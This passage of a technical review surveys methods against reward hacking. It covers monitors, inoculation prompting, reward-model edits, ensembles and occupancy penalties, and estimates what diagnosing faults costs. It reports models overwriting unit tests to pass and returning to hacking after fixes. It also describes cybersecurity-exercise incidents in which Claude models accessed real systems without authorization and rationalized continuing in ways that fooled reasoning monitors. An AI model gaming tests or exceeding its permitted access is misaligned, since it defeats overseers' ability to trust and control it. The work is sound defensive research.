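Correcting the weight produced biographies in which the reference text supported 49% of claims, compared with 32% when the same fault was handled by leaving the weight alone and penalizing what the judge flagged. The penalty almost eliminated responses that met the definition of a hack, but the model learned much less about getting facts right than it did with the corrected weight. A developer who knows that the weight is wrong should correct it. Monitors are more useful when the developer can recognize the bad behaviour but can't repair the reward that causes it.

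An earlier conference abstract of *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* said hacking in these two tasks fell from 70–100% to 0%. The full paper claims only that some remedies reduced hacking to its level before training. It reports that no method fully removed hacking without affecting performance, and that monitoring is no substitute for careful design of the training environment. All runs in the full paper used the same very weak KL penalty, so it does not compare the remedies with a stronger generic limit.

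### Asking for the hack

Developers can also use inoculation prompting against a particular hack. They tell the model during training that the hack is allowed or wanted, then remove the prompt afterwards, hoping the model has learned to hack only when asked. This requires some diagnosis, since the prompt has to describe the behaviour or at least the kind of situation where it occurs.

The first benchmark evaluated it on the test-overwriting loophole. One prompt told the model that its only objective was to pass the tests. Another presented the task as a search for weaknesses in the training environment, and a third described the loophole explicitly. The protection was modest and varied widely between runs. Some models rarely hacked once the prompt was removed, while others had learned the hack almost completely. Combining the first and third prompts gave the most protection but also reduced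 programming performance the most.

Capability plausibly falls because training still rewards hacks and the prompt encourages them, so the model spends much of its training writing programs that teach it little about solving problems. A penalty or a repaired test redirects that training towards real solutions.

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) found that inoculation prompting in a larger model reduced emergent misalignment, which reward hacking can also cause. This result is compatible with the weaker results on Qwen3-4B, because a model may keep hacking its programming tasks without becoming untrustworthy elsewhere. That would satisfy a developer worried about general misalignment but not one who needs working code.

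### Correcting the features behind the reward

Some methods search a model's internals for a pattern that corresponds to hacking, then change the reward or the training wherever that pattern appears. They rely on fewer assumptions about the exact form of the hack, but they need a way to tell the harmful pattern from useful ones.

Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, call their method Advantage Modification. They wrote pairs of sentences on subjects other than programming, in which one sentence takes an illegitimate shortcut and the other pursues the real goal. The average difference in the model's internal activity between the two gives a "shortcut direction". During training, they measure how strongly each response points in that direction and compare it with the other responses in its group. If *z* is the number of standard deviations above the group's average, a response with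 positive *z* has its reward *r* changed to

*r*′ = *r*(1 − α/(1 + e^(−*z*))).

At α = 2, the strength they chose, the bracket is negative for every positive *z*. A successful hack worth 3.5 points with *z* = 1 would receive a reward of about −1.6. Responses with shortcut scores at or below the average keep their reward, so the model gains nothing by lowering the score further.

They tested the method on the same kind of LeetCode loophole. They measured hacking with the loophole open and programming skill with it closed.

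| Model | Hacks, untreated | Hacks, treated | Solved, untreated | Solved, treated | Solved, trained without loophole |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 99.9% | 24.9% | 1.2% | 12.0% | 15.2% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | 78.9% | 15.1% | 1.9% | 5.1% | 6.8% |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 79.0% | 18.1% | 11.5% | 20.1% | – |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 75.2% | 16.0% | 14.0% | 24.5% | – |

The treatment recovered 77% of the performance Phi had lost because of the loophole and 65% of what Llama had lost. When Wu and Tang applied it to training without the loophole, Phi's score fell from 15.2% to 15.0% and Llama's did not change. That is an unusually small loss for a precaution, although the tests cover only one kind of fault. A penalty from a general-purpose judge reduced hacking nearly as much, to 31.6% for Phi and 23.6% for Llama, but recovered less programming skill.

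The method relies only partly on diagnosing the failure. The sentence pairs don't mention test files, but Wu and Tang chose the shortcut direction because it tracked this hack better than the directions for deception and for awareness of being evaluated. A different fault might need a different direction. Wu and Tang also acknowledge that denying the model permission to edit the tests is generally simpler.

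In *IR3*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) start from a model already trained on a flawed reward. They train a new network to pick out one response by this model from among several that the model gave before that training. To do this well, the network has to score responses roughly as the original reward did. Another network then breaks the score into a sum of features. Using 100 to 500 known examples of reward hacking, they look for features that raise the score and contribute at least two standard deviations more in those examples than usual.

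They then retrain the model with a corrected reward. Their results include the closest thing to a direct comparison of diagnosed fixes and generic limits. The first two columns come from a test with a known true reward, the third from a test of bias towards long answers, and the last two from a test of excessive caution.

| Method | True reward | Proxy reward minus true reward | Win rate at equal length | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests refused |
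|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.52 | 1.86 | 50.0% | 23.4% | 89.8% |
| KL penalty | 3.78 | 1.42 | 54.8% | 18.2% | 88.2% |
| Clipped rewards | 3.72 | 1.48 | 53.8% | 19.5% | 89.2% |
| Hacking features ignored | 4.21 | 0.62 | 63.5% | 10.8% | 90.8% |
| Hacking features penalized | 4.38 | 0.41 | 67.2% | 8.2% | 91.2% |

Penalizing the features raised the true reward by 0.86 over ordinary training, more than three times the gain from the KL penalty. It also made the model less likely to refuse harmless requests but no more likely to answer harmful ones.

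The comparison favours the diagnosed fixes in some respects. Each generic limit is reported at only one strength, and the gain from a KL penalty depends heavily on its strength. The repair also includes its own KL penalty, anchored to the already trained model, so the comparison is between a limit alone and a repair combined with a limit. Beigi and colleagues say that general capabilities stayed within 3% of the original model's, but their main comparison includes no maths or knowledge scores for the repaired models.

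### Editing the reward model directly

A cheaper method changes the reward model without retraining it. Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *HARVE*, use the fact that many reward models end with a simple weighted sum. The model turns a response into a list of numbers *h*, and the score is *w* · *h*, where *w* is a fixed list of weights. Liu and colleagues take pairs of responses in which the reward model wrongly prefers the flawed one. The average difference in *h* between the flawed and the good responses, scaled to length one, is a direction *v* that the model overvalues. For a single direction, the edit is

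*w*_new = *w* − α(*w* · *v*)*v*.

Multiplying by *v* gives *w*_new · *v* = (1 − α)(*w* · *v*). At α = 1 the direction has no effect on the score the edited model gives a response, and above 1 it lowers the score. The best values of α ranged from 1.1 to 2.5, so the best edit penalized the direction in every case. To correct several kinds of fault, the method removes all their directions together.

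Liu and colleagues built a benchmark of 1,203 pairs, each containing a good response and one with a planted fault, such as an unsupported citation or a missing caveat. They edited eight reward models with 0.6 to 20 billion parameters, targeting the three or four professional categories where each did worst. In those categories, the edited models preferred the good response more often, by an average of 21 percentage points according to the paper's summary and 24 according to its detailed results. Fine-tuning on a mixture that included the same examples produced a gain of about 7 points.

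The effect on other categories was small but not always positive. Scores rose for five models and fell for three, by 0.4 to 1.9 points, although according to the text all eight improved. An average can also hide a larger loss on one subject. On a separate benchmark, one 3-billion-parameter reward model improved from 32% to 64% on chat but fell from 36% to 29% on maths.

This study did not train a language model against the edited reward models. The results show that the edits correct judgments on existing responses, but training would push a policy toward new responses that the edited model overrates. In the experiments with monitors, accuracy before training predicted little about performance during it, so the edited models' accuracy on existing responses may not carry over to training.

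### Why correcting for length is not enough

Developers can try to correct a reward model's bias towards long answers by subtracting a penalty for each extra word. Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested a length correction in methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model. The correction changed the trade-off between quality and distance from the reference policy, but overoptimization still occurred.

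One would expect this if length is only one of several errors. A partial repair allows more optimization before performance peaks, but performance still declines after that, so a developer who then removes every limit on optimization will eventually lose what the repair gained.

Later work suggests what the other errors might be. In the test of length bias, Beigi and colleagues found 22 features associated with hacking, which fell into four groups: needless elaboration, repetition, unnecessary caveats and padding with lists. Penalizing length raised the win rate at equal length from 50% to 56.2%, while penalizing the features themselves raised it to 67.2%. Liu and colleagues estimated a general "style" direction, covering length, polish and confidence, and removed it from their reward models. This lowered accuracy on the targeted categories by 0.8 points on average. Removing only the part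 of each hacking direction unrelated to style raised accuracy by 5.3 points, and removing the whole direction raised it by 16.7. In these reward models, style and the specific faults were too closely connected to correct separately.

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem where a language model grades answers against a list of criteria. The hacks are often subtle and involve several of the judge's biases at once, which makes it harder to isolate and fix a single cause.

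### Does a repaired fault give way to another?

Some evidence, mostly from incidental observations, suggests that fixing one failure can leave others in place or lead to new ones. In the biography task, the model began to write extremely simple statements instead of coherent sentences. A penalty for text at a low reading level fixed this, but the model could still invent facts when the reward overvalued detail. In the first coding benchmark, perfect screening removed every successful hack from training, yet attempts to overwrite the tests continued to grow. In the degenerate runs under strong penalties, the model stopped producing correct programs while it adapted to the monitor.

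Wu and Tang saw their models change method without any fix. In the first ten steps or so, the models often rewrote the tests but earned little reward, because their programs failed the rewritten tests too. The models then tried to solve the tasks honestly. From about step 25 they went back to rewriting the tests, this time successfully. The same pattern appeared in all five runs for each of the two models.

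To find out why the hacking returned, the researchers limited how many correct programs could contribute to each update. The lower the limit, the sooner the models went back to hacking. When the researchers used easier problems, Phi-4-mini kept solving them honestly, but Llama, which still solved fewer of them, returned to hacking. If honest solutions are rarely rewarded, a model still has a strong incentive to find another hack after a fix blocks the first.

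Training on easier problems targets a cause that several hacks may share. In the Qwen3-4B experiments, replacing the standard problems with easier ones raised the initial success rate from 20% to 49%. Without any monitor, and with the loophole still open, the share of runs that ended in hacking fell from 100% to 60%, and hacking began about 70 steps later on average. Final performance on the original test problems was about 4 percentage points higher. To check whether hacking was only delayed, the experimenters extended the runs on easy problems from 400 to 800 steps, and the results barely changed.

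## Can a limit spare good behaviour without a full diagnosis?

Developers who have not found the fault in a reward may still have some idea of where it is unreliable, and they can limit optimization mainly there. Gradient regularization does this by treating the reward as suspect where it is steep. Other methods use different warning signs, such as disagreement between reward models or situations that the old model rarely encountered. The limit spares good behaviour only if the warning sign accompanies the reward's errors, so choosing a sign means guessing at the fault.

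### Penalizing only suspicious samples

In *GARDO* (2025), He, Ye and colleagues trained an image generator, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, on two rewards that a computer can calculate. One measured whether the text in an image was correct, and the other whether the image had the right objects in the right numbers and positions. Without a limit, the generator earned high scores with noisy images and blurred backgrounds.

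Their method, GARDO, applies the KL penalty to only about a tenth of the images in each batch. It ranks the batch by the proxy reward and again by two auxiliary reward models, which predict how attractive people will find an image and which images they will prefer. The uncertainty of an image is

*U* = (share of the batch it beats on the proxy) − (average share it beats on the auxiliary models).

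Suppose an image beats 95% of the batch on the proxy. If it beats 30% and 40% on the auxiliary models, *U* is 0.60 and the penalty probably applies. If it beats 85% and 90%, *U* is 0.075 and the penalty probably doesn't apply.

GARDO also resets the reference policy to the current model whenever the KL divergence passes a threshold, or after a fixed number of steps if the threshold isn't reached. Ackermann and colleagues used similar resets for summaries. A third component gives more weight to good images that look different from the others generated for the same prompt. The preference score in the table comes from HPSv3, a model of human preferences that was not used in training.

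| | Text reward | Preference score after text training | Object reward | Preference score after object training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.58 | 9.70 | 0.63 | 9.70 |
| No penalty | 0.92 | 8.32 | 0.94 | 6.91 |
| KL penalty on every image | 0.86 | 9.89 | 0.81 | 10.17 |
| Selective penalty and resets | 0.91 | 9.22 | 0.95 | 8.61 |
| Full GARDO | 0.92 | 9.75 | 0.95 | 9.27 |

The uniform penalty lowered the text reward by 6 points and the object reward by 13, and GARDO recovered both losses in full. But both are proxy rewards, and on the object task GARDO's preference score was lower than the uniform penalty's and the untrained model's. GARDO therefore loosened the penalty's limit on training but also lost some of its protection. These results also don't separate the effect of selecting images from the effect of the resets.

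A counting test by He and colleagues gives better evidence of real capability. They trained the generator on images of one to nine objects and then asked it for ten. It succeeded 38% of the time with GARDO, 28% without a penalty, 27% with a weak uniform penalty and 9% with a stronger one.

The method assumes that the auxiliary models do not share the proxy's errors. If all three overrate the same flaw, *U* stays low and the flaw goes unpenalized. A plain but perfectly legible sign could be penalized wrongly, since the auxiliary models might rank it low for its looks. Choosing the auxiliary models therefore takes some diagnosis, because someone has to realize that a reward for legible text ignores the rest of the image and then find models that judge the rest.

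### Subtracting uncertainty from the reward

Developers can also use uncertainty to lower the reward itself. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive a formula for this in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They start with a reward model that gives each response a probability distribution *p* over possible rewards *r*. They then imagine an adversary who can replace *p* with a less favourable distribution *Q*, at a price of β for each nat of KL divergence. The worst the adversary can do is

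*r̃* = min over *Q* of {E_Q[*r*] + β KL(*Q* ‖ *p*)} = −β log E_p[exp(−*r*/β)].

The adversary's best choice is to multiply each probability in *p* by exp(−*r*/β) and rescale, which moves probability towards low rewards. If *p* is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the formula becomes

*r̃* = μ − σ²/(2β).

Training then maximizes *r̃* with the usual KL penalty. Hahami and colleagues use the same β for both purposes to keep the formula simple, but they note that the two values can differ.

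Accounting for uncertainty in the reward can change the relative probability of two responses with the same average reward, which a KL penalty alone can't do. It multiplies each response's probability by a further exp(−σ²/(2β²)), where σ is the standard deviation of the reward estimate. At β = 0.25, a response with σ = 0.5 becomes about seven times rarer relative to one whose reward is certain. If the reward estimate is uncertain for a hack but certain for an honest solution, the honest solution becomes relatively more likely.

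Developers usually estimate *p* from an ensemble, a group of reward models that score the same response. Suppose eight of ten models give a response 2 and two give it −1. The exact formula gives 0.43 at β = 1 and −0.60 at β = 0.25. It approaches the average score, 1.4, as β grows and the lowest score, −1, as β shrinks, so two rules that developers already use, averaging the models and taking their minimum, are its extreme cases. The version for normal distributions gives −1.48 at β = 0.25, which is lower than any of the ten scores.

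Hahami and colleagues still recommend the normal version for small ensembles, because the shape of *p* is hard to estimate from a few models. With five models, even the variance estimate has a typical relative error of about 71%. The method also needs σ to be large where the average score is wrong. The paper contains no experiments, so it doesn't estimate how much performance the formula would recover compared with a uniform penalty. But the pessimistic reward model described earlier worked better without a KL penalty, which suggests that the general approach can make the uniform penalty unnecessary.

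### When reward models share an error

*Helping or Herding* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues at Google, 2023) tested how much ensembles help. The researchers built ensembles of five reward models that differed either from the start of pretraining or only in fine-tuning, and used them to choose the best of several summaries. A larger reward model rated the chosen summary above an ordinary one 85.3% of the time when a single model chose it, 87.3% with the ensemble that differed only in fine-tuning, and 90% with the ensemble that differed from the start of pretraining. Reinforcement learning against the ensembles also gave a better reward for the same KL divergence, but the researchers used the ensembles alongside a KL penalty, not in place of one.

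The ensembles did not stop hacks that all their members rewarded. In one task, lists made up about 8% of the answers in the training data but roughly half after reinforcement learning. Summaries doubled in length in another task, and in a third, which rewarded factual accuracy, they became shorter and left out numbers. Optimization pushes the model being trained away from the data the ensembles were trained on. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles measure uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad responses in that data, but underestimate it far from the data, where all the members may extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

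*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) reports the same failure with several language models as judges. Accuracy on GSM8K maths problems rose and then fell, while the combined reward kept rising. The model had learned reasoning patterns that most of the judges accepted even though the solutions were wrong.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, explain mathematically why disagreement misses such errors. Suppose each of *J* judges makes an error *c* that they all share, plus an independent error *u* of its own. Then

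variance of the average judge's error = Var(*c*) + Var(*u*)/*J*

expected disagreement = Var(*u*) × (*J* − 1)/*J*.

Adding judges reduces only the part of the error they don't share, and the shared part does not show up in their disagreement. In one test, four judges were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones. If the judges' errors have equal variance, that implies an average correlation of about 0.56, and even an unlimited number of judges with that correlation would be equivalent to only 1.8 independent ones.

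They also prove that no analysis of the scores can reveal an error that all the judges share. If every judge overrates a response by one point, the scores are the same as if the response were one point better and the judges were right. Developers therefore need information beyond the scores to detect the error, just as they provably need more than a verifier's results to guarantee selective control.

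A further test compared ways of combining five judges' scores to choose among 32 answers to each maths problem. Averaging the scores picked a correct answer for 10% of the problems, although about 37% had a correct answer among the 32. Using the lowest score or penalizing disagreement between judges raised the figure to 10.8%, but the difference is within the margin of error. The model that wrote the answers solved only 3% of the problems per attempt, so the test could easily miss a modest advantage.

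Afrin and Shihab then tried to bound the error on maths problems, using known answers as an outside check. With 80 pairs of responses, the bound was too loose to be useful, and they estimate that a useful one would require about 100,000 pairs. An ensemble can be used without a description of the fault, but working out how far to trust agreement among its members can require many reliable measurements.

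### Avoiding unfamiliar situations

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, use familiarity as the signal. They assume that the proxy correlates with the true reward in the situations the reference policy usually encounters, but may be wrong elsewhere. In their traffic simulation, a few self-driving cars help regulate the flow of human drivers, and the proxy is average speed. Higher speeds normally mean shorter journeys, but cars trained on the proxy learned to block the on-ramps, which kept motorway traffic fast and left other drivers waiting indefinitely.

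A policy's occupancy measure is how often it takes each action in each situation. Karwowski and colleagues used it for their stopping rule, and Laidlaw and colleagues penalize the χ² divergence between the new policy's occupancy measure and the reference policy's. If a situation is *L* times as common under the new policy as under the reference policy, it contributes *L* − 1 to the χ² divergence but only log *L* to the KL divergence. Both contributions are weighted by how common the situation is under the new policy.

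Measure the gains in proxy and true reward in standard deviations under the reference policy, and let ρ be the correlation. For any policy that stays within the situations the reference policy can reach,

true gain ≥ (1/ρ) × (proxy gain − √((1 − ρ²) χ²)).

Suppose the proxy has risen by 0.8 standard deviations and χ² is 1. If ρ is 0.8, the true reward has risen by at least 0.25 standard deviations. If ρ is 0.4, the bound is negative, so the true reward may have fallen.

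The table gives the true reward in five tasks, and higher is better. In the glucose task, an agent controls insulin doses, and the proxy prioritizes reducing their cost. In the pandemic task, an agent sets restrictions, and the proxy leaves out their political downsides. In the tomato task, a robot can stand in a sprinkler, where all the plants look watered to it.

| Task | Reference policy | No limit | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on occupancy | Trained on true reward |
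|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | – |

In the glucose task, the occupancy penalty achieved 86% of the improvement from training on the true reward, while the ordinary KL penalty achieved none. Giving slightly less insulin at each step hardly changes any single decision, but over time it takes the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. In the traffic task, the occupancy penalty achieved 84% of the possible improvement and the KL penalty 70%. In the pandemic task, the figures were 11% and less than 1%. When a chatbot gives a single response, there are no later situations, so the occupancy and action penalties are the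 same and only the change from KL to χ² matters.

These figures use the penalty strength that gave each method the highest true reward. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, point out that developers can't choose the strength this way when the true reward is unknown. They also found that the original version of the method undertrained the classifier it uses to estimate *L*, which learns to distinguish the new policy's situations from the reference policy's. Policies could therefore still reach situations that the reference policy never encountered. Training the classifier more made this much rarer.

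Liu and colleagues derive a tighter bound by considering every reward with the assumed correlation and taking the worst. With *g* for the proxy gain, it is

true gain ≥ ρ*g* − √(1 − ρ²) × √(χ² − *g*²).

In the example with ρ = 0.8, this guarantees 0.28 standard deviations instead of 0.25. If the reward is a weighted sum of known features, developers can also use the calculation to find which weights would harm the policy most, so they know which parts of the proxy to inspect first.

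The occupancy penalty needs less diagnosis than an ensemble of carefully chosen judges. Developers must estimate the correlation under the reference policy, but they can do this by auditing ordinary behaviour before any hack appears. The drawback is that the penalty treats all unfamiliar behaviour alike. The rise in Qwen3-4B's test overwriting from about 0.1% to 79% of responses would by itself add about 5 nats to the KL divergence and over 600 to χ². A correct algorithm would add the same amount if its frequency rose from 0.1% to 79%.

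### Tuning how hard to select

Developers who have some trusted measurements can use them to set the strength of a limit. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, do this for best-of-*n* selection. Let *u* be a response's percentile on the proxy, from 0 to 1, and *t*(*u*) the average true reward at that percentile. Best-of-*n* selects percentile *u* with density *nu*^(*n*−1), so the expected true reward is

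∫ *t*(*u*) *nu*^(*n*−1) d*u*, taken from 0 to 1.

"Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models" proves that as the number of sampled responses, *n*, grows, the expected true reward changes direction at most once. If it rises and then falls, there is a single best *n*. The paper's algorithm, HedgeTune, uses a sample of responses with both proxy and true rewards to find this *n*, where the slope is zero.

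HedgeTune can also tune a softer kind of selection, which draws *n* responses and picks one with probability proportional to exp(λ × proxy score). When λ is zero, the choice is random, and when λ is very large, it is ordinary best-of-*n*. At the best λ, the covariance between *u* and the true reward among the selected responses reaches zero, so a higher proxy score no longer predicts a better response.

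Khalaf and colleagues tested this on 60,000 responses to one prompt, with a proxy that matched the true reward except in the top 5% of scores, where they reversed the relation between the two. With about 50 or more draws, tuned soft selection achieved about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-*n*. With reward models trained on noisy preferences, tuning also found the peak in true reward when there was one. When the proxy was misleading throughout, the best setting was to ignore it. They compared tuning with unrestrained selection, not with a uniform KL penalty, so the 10% does not measure how much more true reward selective restraint preserves than uniform restraint.

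The method mainly requires the true rewards. Khalaf and colleagues suggest that a stronger language model could supply them, but it might make some of the same errors as the proxy. The tuning also depends on the sampled prompts and responses, so developers may need to repeat it when either changes.

A tuned limit can still achieve much less true reward than the same measurements allow. Suppose the true reward equals *u* up to the 95th percentile and is zero above it. The best cap is four draws, which gives an average true reward of 0.62. At 50 draws, the average falls to 0.07. Developers with the same measurements could instead discard every response above the 95th percentile and take the best of the rest, which would average 0.93 with 50 draws. Discarding those responses is a crude diagnosed fix because it targets a known region of error, even though nobody knows why they score so well.

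## What does it cost to find the cause, and when is that cheaper than a limit?

Before developers can repair a reward, they have to notice that something is wrong, get reliable judgements of which responses are bad, and work out why the reward favours them. They then have to test the repair, and they may have to repeat all of these steps for the next fault. Researchers have published figures for some of these steps, mostly for faults they already knew about.

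### Noticing a failure

Rare failures cost more to notice than common ones. If a small share *h* of responses are hacks, developers must check about 3/*h* responses at random to have a 95% chance of seeing one. After training, 79% of the Qwen3-4B coding model's responses were hacks, so two checks would have been enough. Before training, the model tried to overwrite the tests in about 0.1% of responses, so developers would have needed about 3,000 checks. If each check takes an expert half an hour at $150 an hour, two checks cost $150 and 3,000 cost $225,000.

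Developers are therefore likely to discover a hack only after the model has learned it. This does little harm if they can discard the model and train a new one, but some failures have consequences before anyone looks for them.

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. Anthropic found three of the incidents by having an AI agent search about 141,000 transcripts. The fourth, from January, was in transcripts that this search missed, and Anthropic found it only in August. The company then searched 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that were flagged, but it found no further cases of similar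 severity.

Anthropic's tests before release had given no warning of misbehaviour this serious. The company had never run a test with mixed signals about whether the exercise was real and no solution within its scope. Some of its newer monitors, which check a model's written reasoning for sabotage and recklessness, would also have missed the worst incident, because the model kept writing that its environment was simulated and the monitor treated this as true. The incidents happened during evaluation, so they are not examples of a model gaming its training reward, but they suggest how much searching a company may have to do to find a cause.

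### Why unknown hacks have no labels

A label judges a response more reliably than the reward does. Known hacks are easy to label, since a few lines of code can flag every program that defines its own `run_tests()`. An unknown hack has no label, because the verifier's records don't distinguish it from a correct program. Developers therefore have no examples to train a classifier on and can't tell a judge what to look for. They can only recheck whether passing programs are correct, using something more reliable than the verifier.

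OpenAI's audits of two programming benchmarks show how much work finding the cause can take. SWE-bench Verified has 500 problems from open-source software projects, each with tests that decide whether a model's code is correct. OpenAI created it in 2024 by having three software engineers review each of 1,699 problems and removing the faulty ones. For *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), engineers re-examined 138 of the remaining problems, which OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138. In 35.5% the tests required particular implementation details, in 18.8% they checked for features that the description didn't mention, and the other flawed problems had different faults. One set of tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, but the description didn't give that name, so a correct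 program that used another name would fail.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then audited it too. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the benchmark's 731 public tasks for two separate reviews. In one, AI agents ran tests and inspected the code, and a researcher made the final decision. In the other, five engineers examined each task. OpenAI concluded that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

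| | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks in the benchmark | 500 | 731 |
| Tasks engineers examined in the audit | 138 | 286 |
| Engineers per task | at least 6 | 5 |
| Individual reviews | at least 828 | 1,430 |
| Tasks engineers judged broken | 82 | 249 |
| Tasks agents and a researcher judged broken | – | 200 |

OpenAI does not give the cost. If each review took an hour at $150, the two audits would have cost about $124,000 and $215,000 in engineers' time.

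Most of the flaws made the tests too strict, which denies reward to good programs, but hacks usually depend on tests that are too loose. In SWE-bench Pro, engineers named poor test coverage, which makes tests too loose, as the main problem in 9.4% of tasks. The agents and researcher, whose review was cheaper, did so in only 4.1%. The audit of SWE-bench Verified was unlikely to find many loose tests, because it covered only problems that o3 often failed, and loose tests are easy to pass.

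These benchmarks measure finished models, but a developer who trained on similar tests would build the same faults into the reward. Overly strict tests also matter for the method that corrects training with partial audits, because its guarantee assumes that the verifier never rejects a correct response. Checking is getting easier, though. OpenAI notes that current models can inspect tests and programs in ways that were recently impractical at this scale.

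Researchers can also get labels by planting the faults themselves. *Investigating reward hacking*, from the non-profit research group EleutherAI, describes about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of exploit. Each exploit has its own leaky verifier, and a secure verifier provides the trusted answer. A program that passes the leaky verifier and fails the secure one looks like a hack. In one training run, however, many such programs were honest attempts with bugs that the leaky verifier's tests didn't cover. Disagreement between the verifiers therefore shows that a program is wrong, but not why it passed the leaky one.

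The results also depended on the model. EleutherAI fine-tuned several models on 13 of 26 kinds of exploit and tested them on the rest, without asking them to look for hacks. GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, exploited about 25% of the test cases, while the larger Qwen 3 32B exploited less than 5%. A developer who studies planted faults in one family of models may learn little about how another family would behave.

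### From labels to a tested repair

The experimenters who planted the `run_tests()` loophole spent $7,909 on their first comparison of remedies, including $7,025 to rent processors and $884 for calls to the Claude model that judged programs. They asked for that amount on Manifund, a website that funds research and charitable projects, to cover their costs. They estimated that one training run with a probe cost about $60.

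The $7,909 total leaves out wages and the cost of discovering the fault, which the experimenters had built themselves. At $150 an hour, that sum would pay for about 53 hours of work, so labour may well have cost more than computing. The total is therefore the computing cost of comparing repairs for a known fault in a small model.

Even that comparison needed repeated runs, because a remedy that failed in one run of three could easily have looked successful if tested only once. Ten runs at $60 each cost $600, but a company whose training runs cost millions of dollars could not afford to repeat them so freely.

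The first explanation for a fault that nobody planted may be wrong. In July, Anthropic described its cybersecurity incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had written that they were in a simulation. It then restarted the models partway through the transcripts with altered evidence and examined their internal activity. Claude Mythos 5, the model in the worst incident, continued to take harmful actions when Anthropic gave it clearer evidence that the environment was not a simulation, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the incidents to recklessness and to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence to justify continuing. A developer who accepted the first explanation might have corrected the network settings and left the model unchanged.

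The company also searched its training data back to the Claude 4 models and found no definite root cause for the biased reasoning. But it found that adding more alignment exercises to reinforcement learning made the reasoning less biased on a separate test, so developers can sometimes reduce a failure without knowing its cause. The improvement is incomplete. In a simulation of the worst incident, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in about 80% of runs, and two newer models still did so in about 30%.

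Investigations take time as well as money, and a developer may pause training until they finish. Anthropic has engaged METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, to investigate the same incidents independently for an initial eight weeks.

### Automating the repair

AI agents can already do some of this work. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) introduced an agent that reduced sycophancy, political bias and one type of jailbreak (a prompt that gets a model to break its rules) with little human help. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), a larger study from Anthropic, gave agents ten failures to reduce: sycophancy, jailbreaks, prompt injection, power seeking, deception, hallucination, social bias, privacy violations, reward hacking and concealed uncertainty.

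For each failure, five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of existing methods, proposed a new one, wrote a short paper describing it, and trained a model with 2 to 7 billion parameters for about half an hour. It then saw its score and tried again. The agents shared their results and could build on each other's code. They were not allowed to copy answers from a stronger model or train on benchmark data, and a monitor read their code to enforce these rules.

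Each failure had three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark, Chen and colleagues calculated the share of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score that the method closed, then took the geometric mean of these shares. A method that did not improve the score on one benchmark therefore scored zero overall. They also disqualified any method that clearly lowered the model's performance in maths, general knowledge or following instructions.

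The agents reduced all ten failures. Their best methods also improved scores on benchmarks the agents had never seen, and worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. To compare the agents with people, Chen and colleagues gave 28 safety researchers up to eight hours each to propose a method, which produced 30 ideas for seven of the failures. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap and the human researchers closed 20%, according to Anthropic's summary.

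The comparison favours the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The human participants could not test or revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 noisy scores. The participants averaged 2.5 years of experience in AI safety and may not represent the strongest researchers. The study also checked only three kinds of capability, so a repair could have reduced others, and it did not test whether the improvements would survive further reinforcement learning on other tasks.

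Even so, the repairs were cheap. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model calls, so five agents working for the full 48 hours cost $960. Eight hours of a researcher's time at the study's rate of $150 an hour cost $1,200. Training 150 candidate methods for half an hour each adds about 75 hours on one processor.

In another test, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8 and could change only the training data. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the resulting Opus model scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten failures. The released version, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%.

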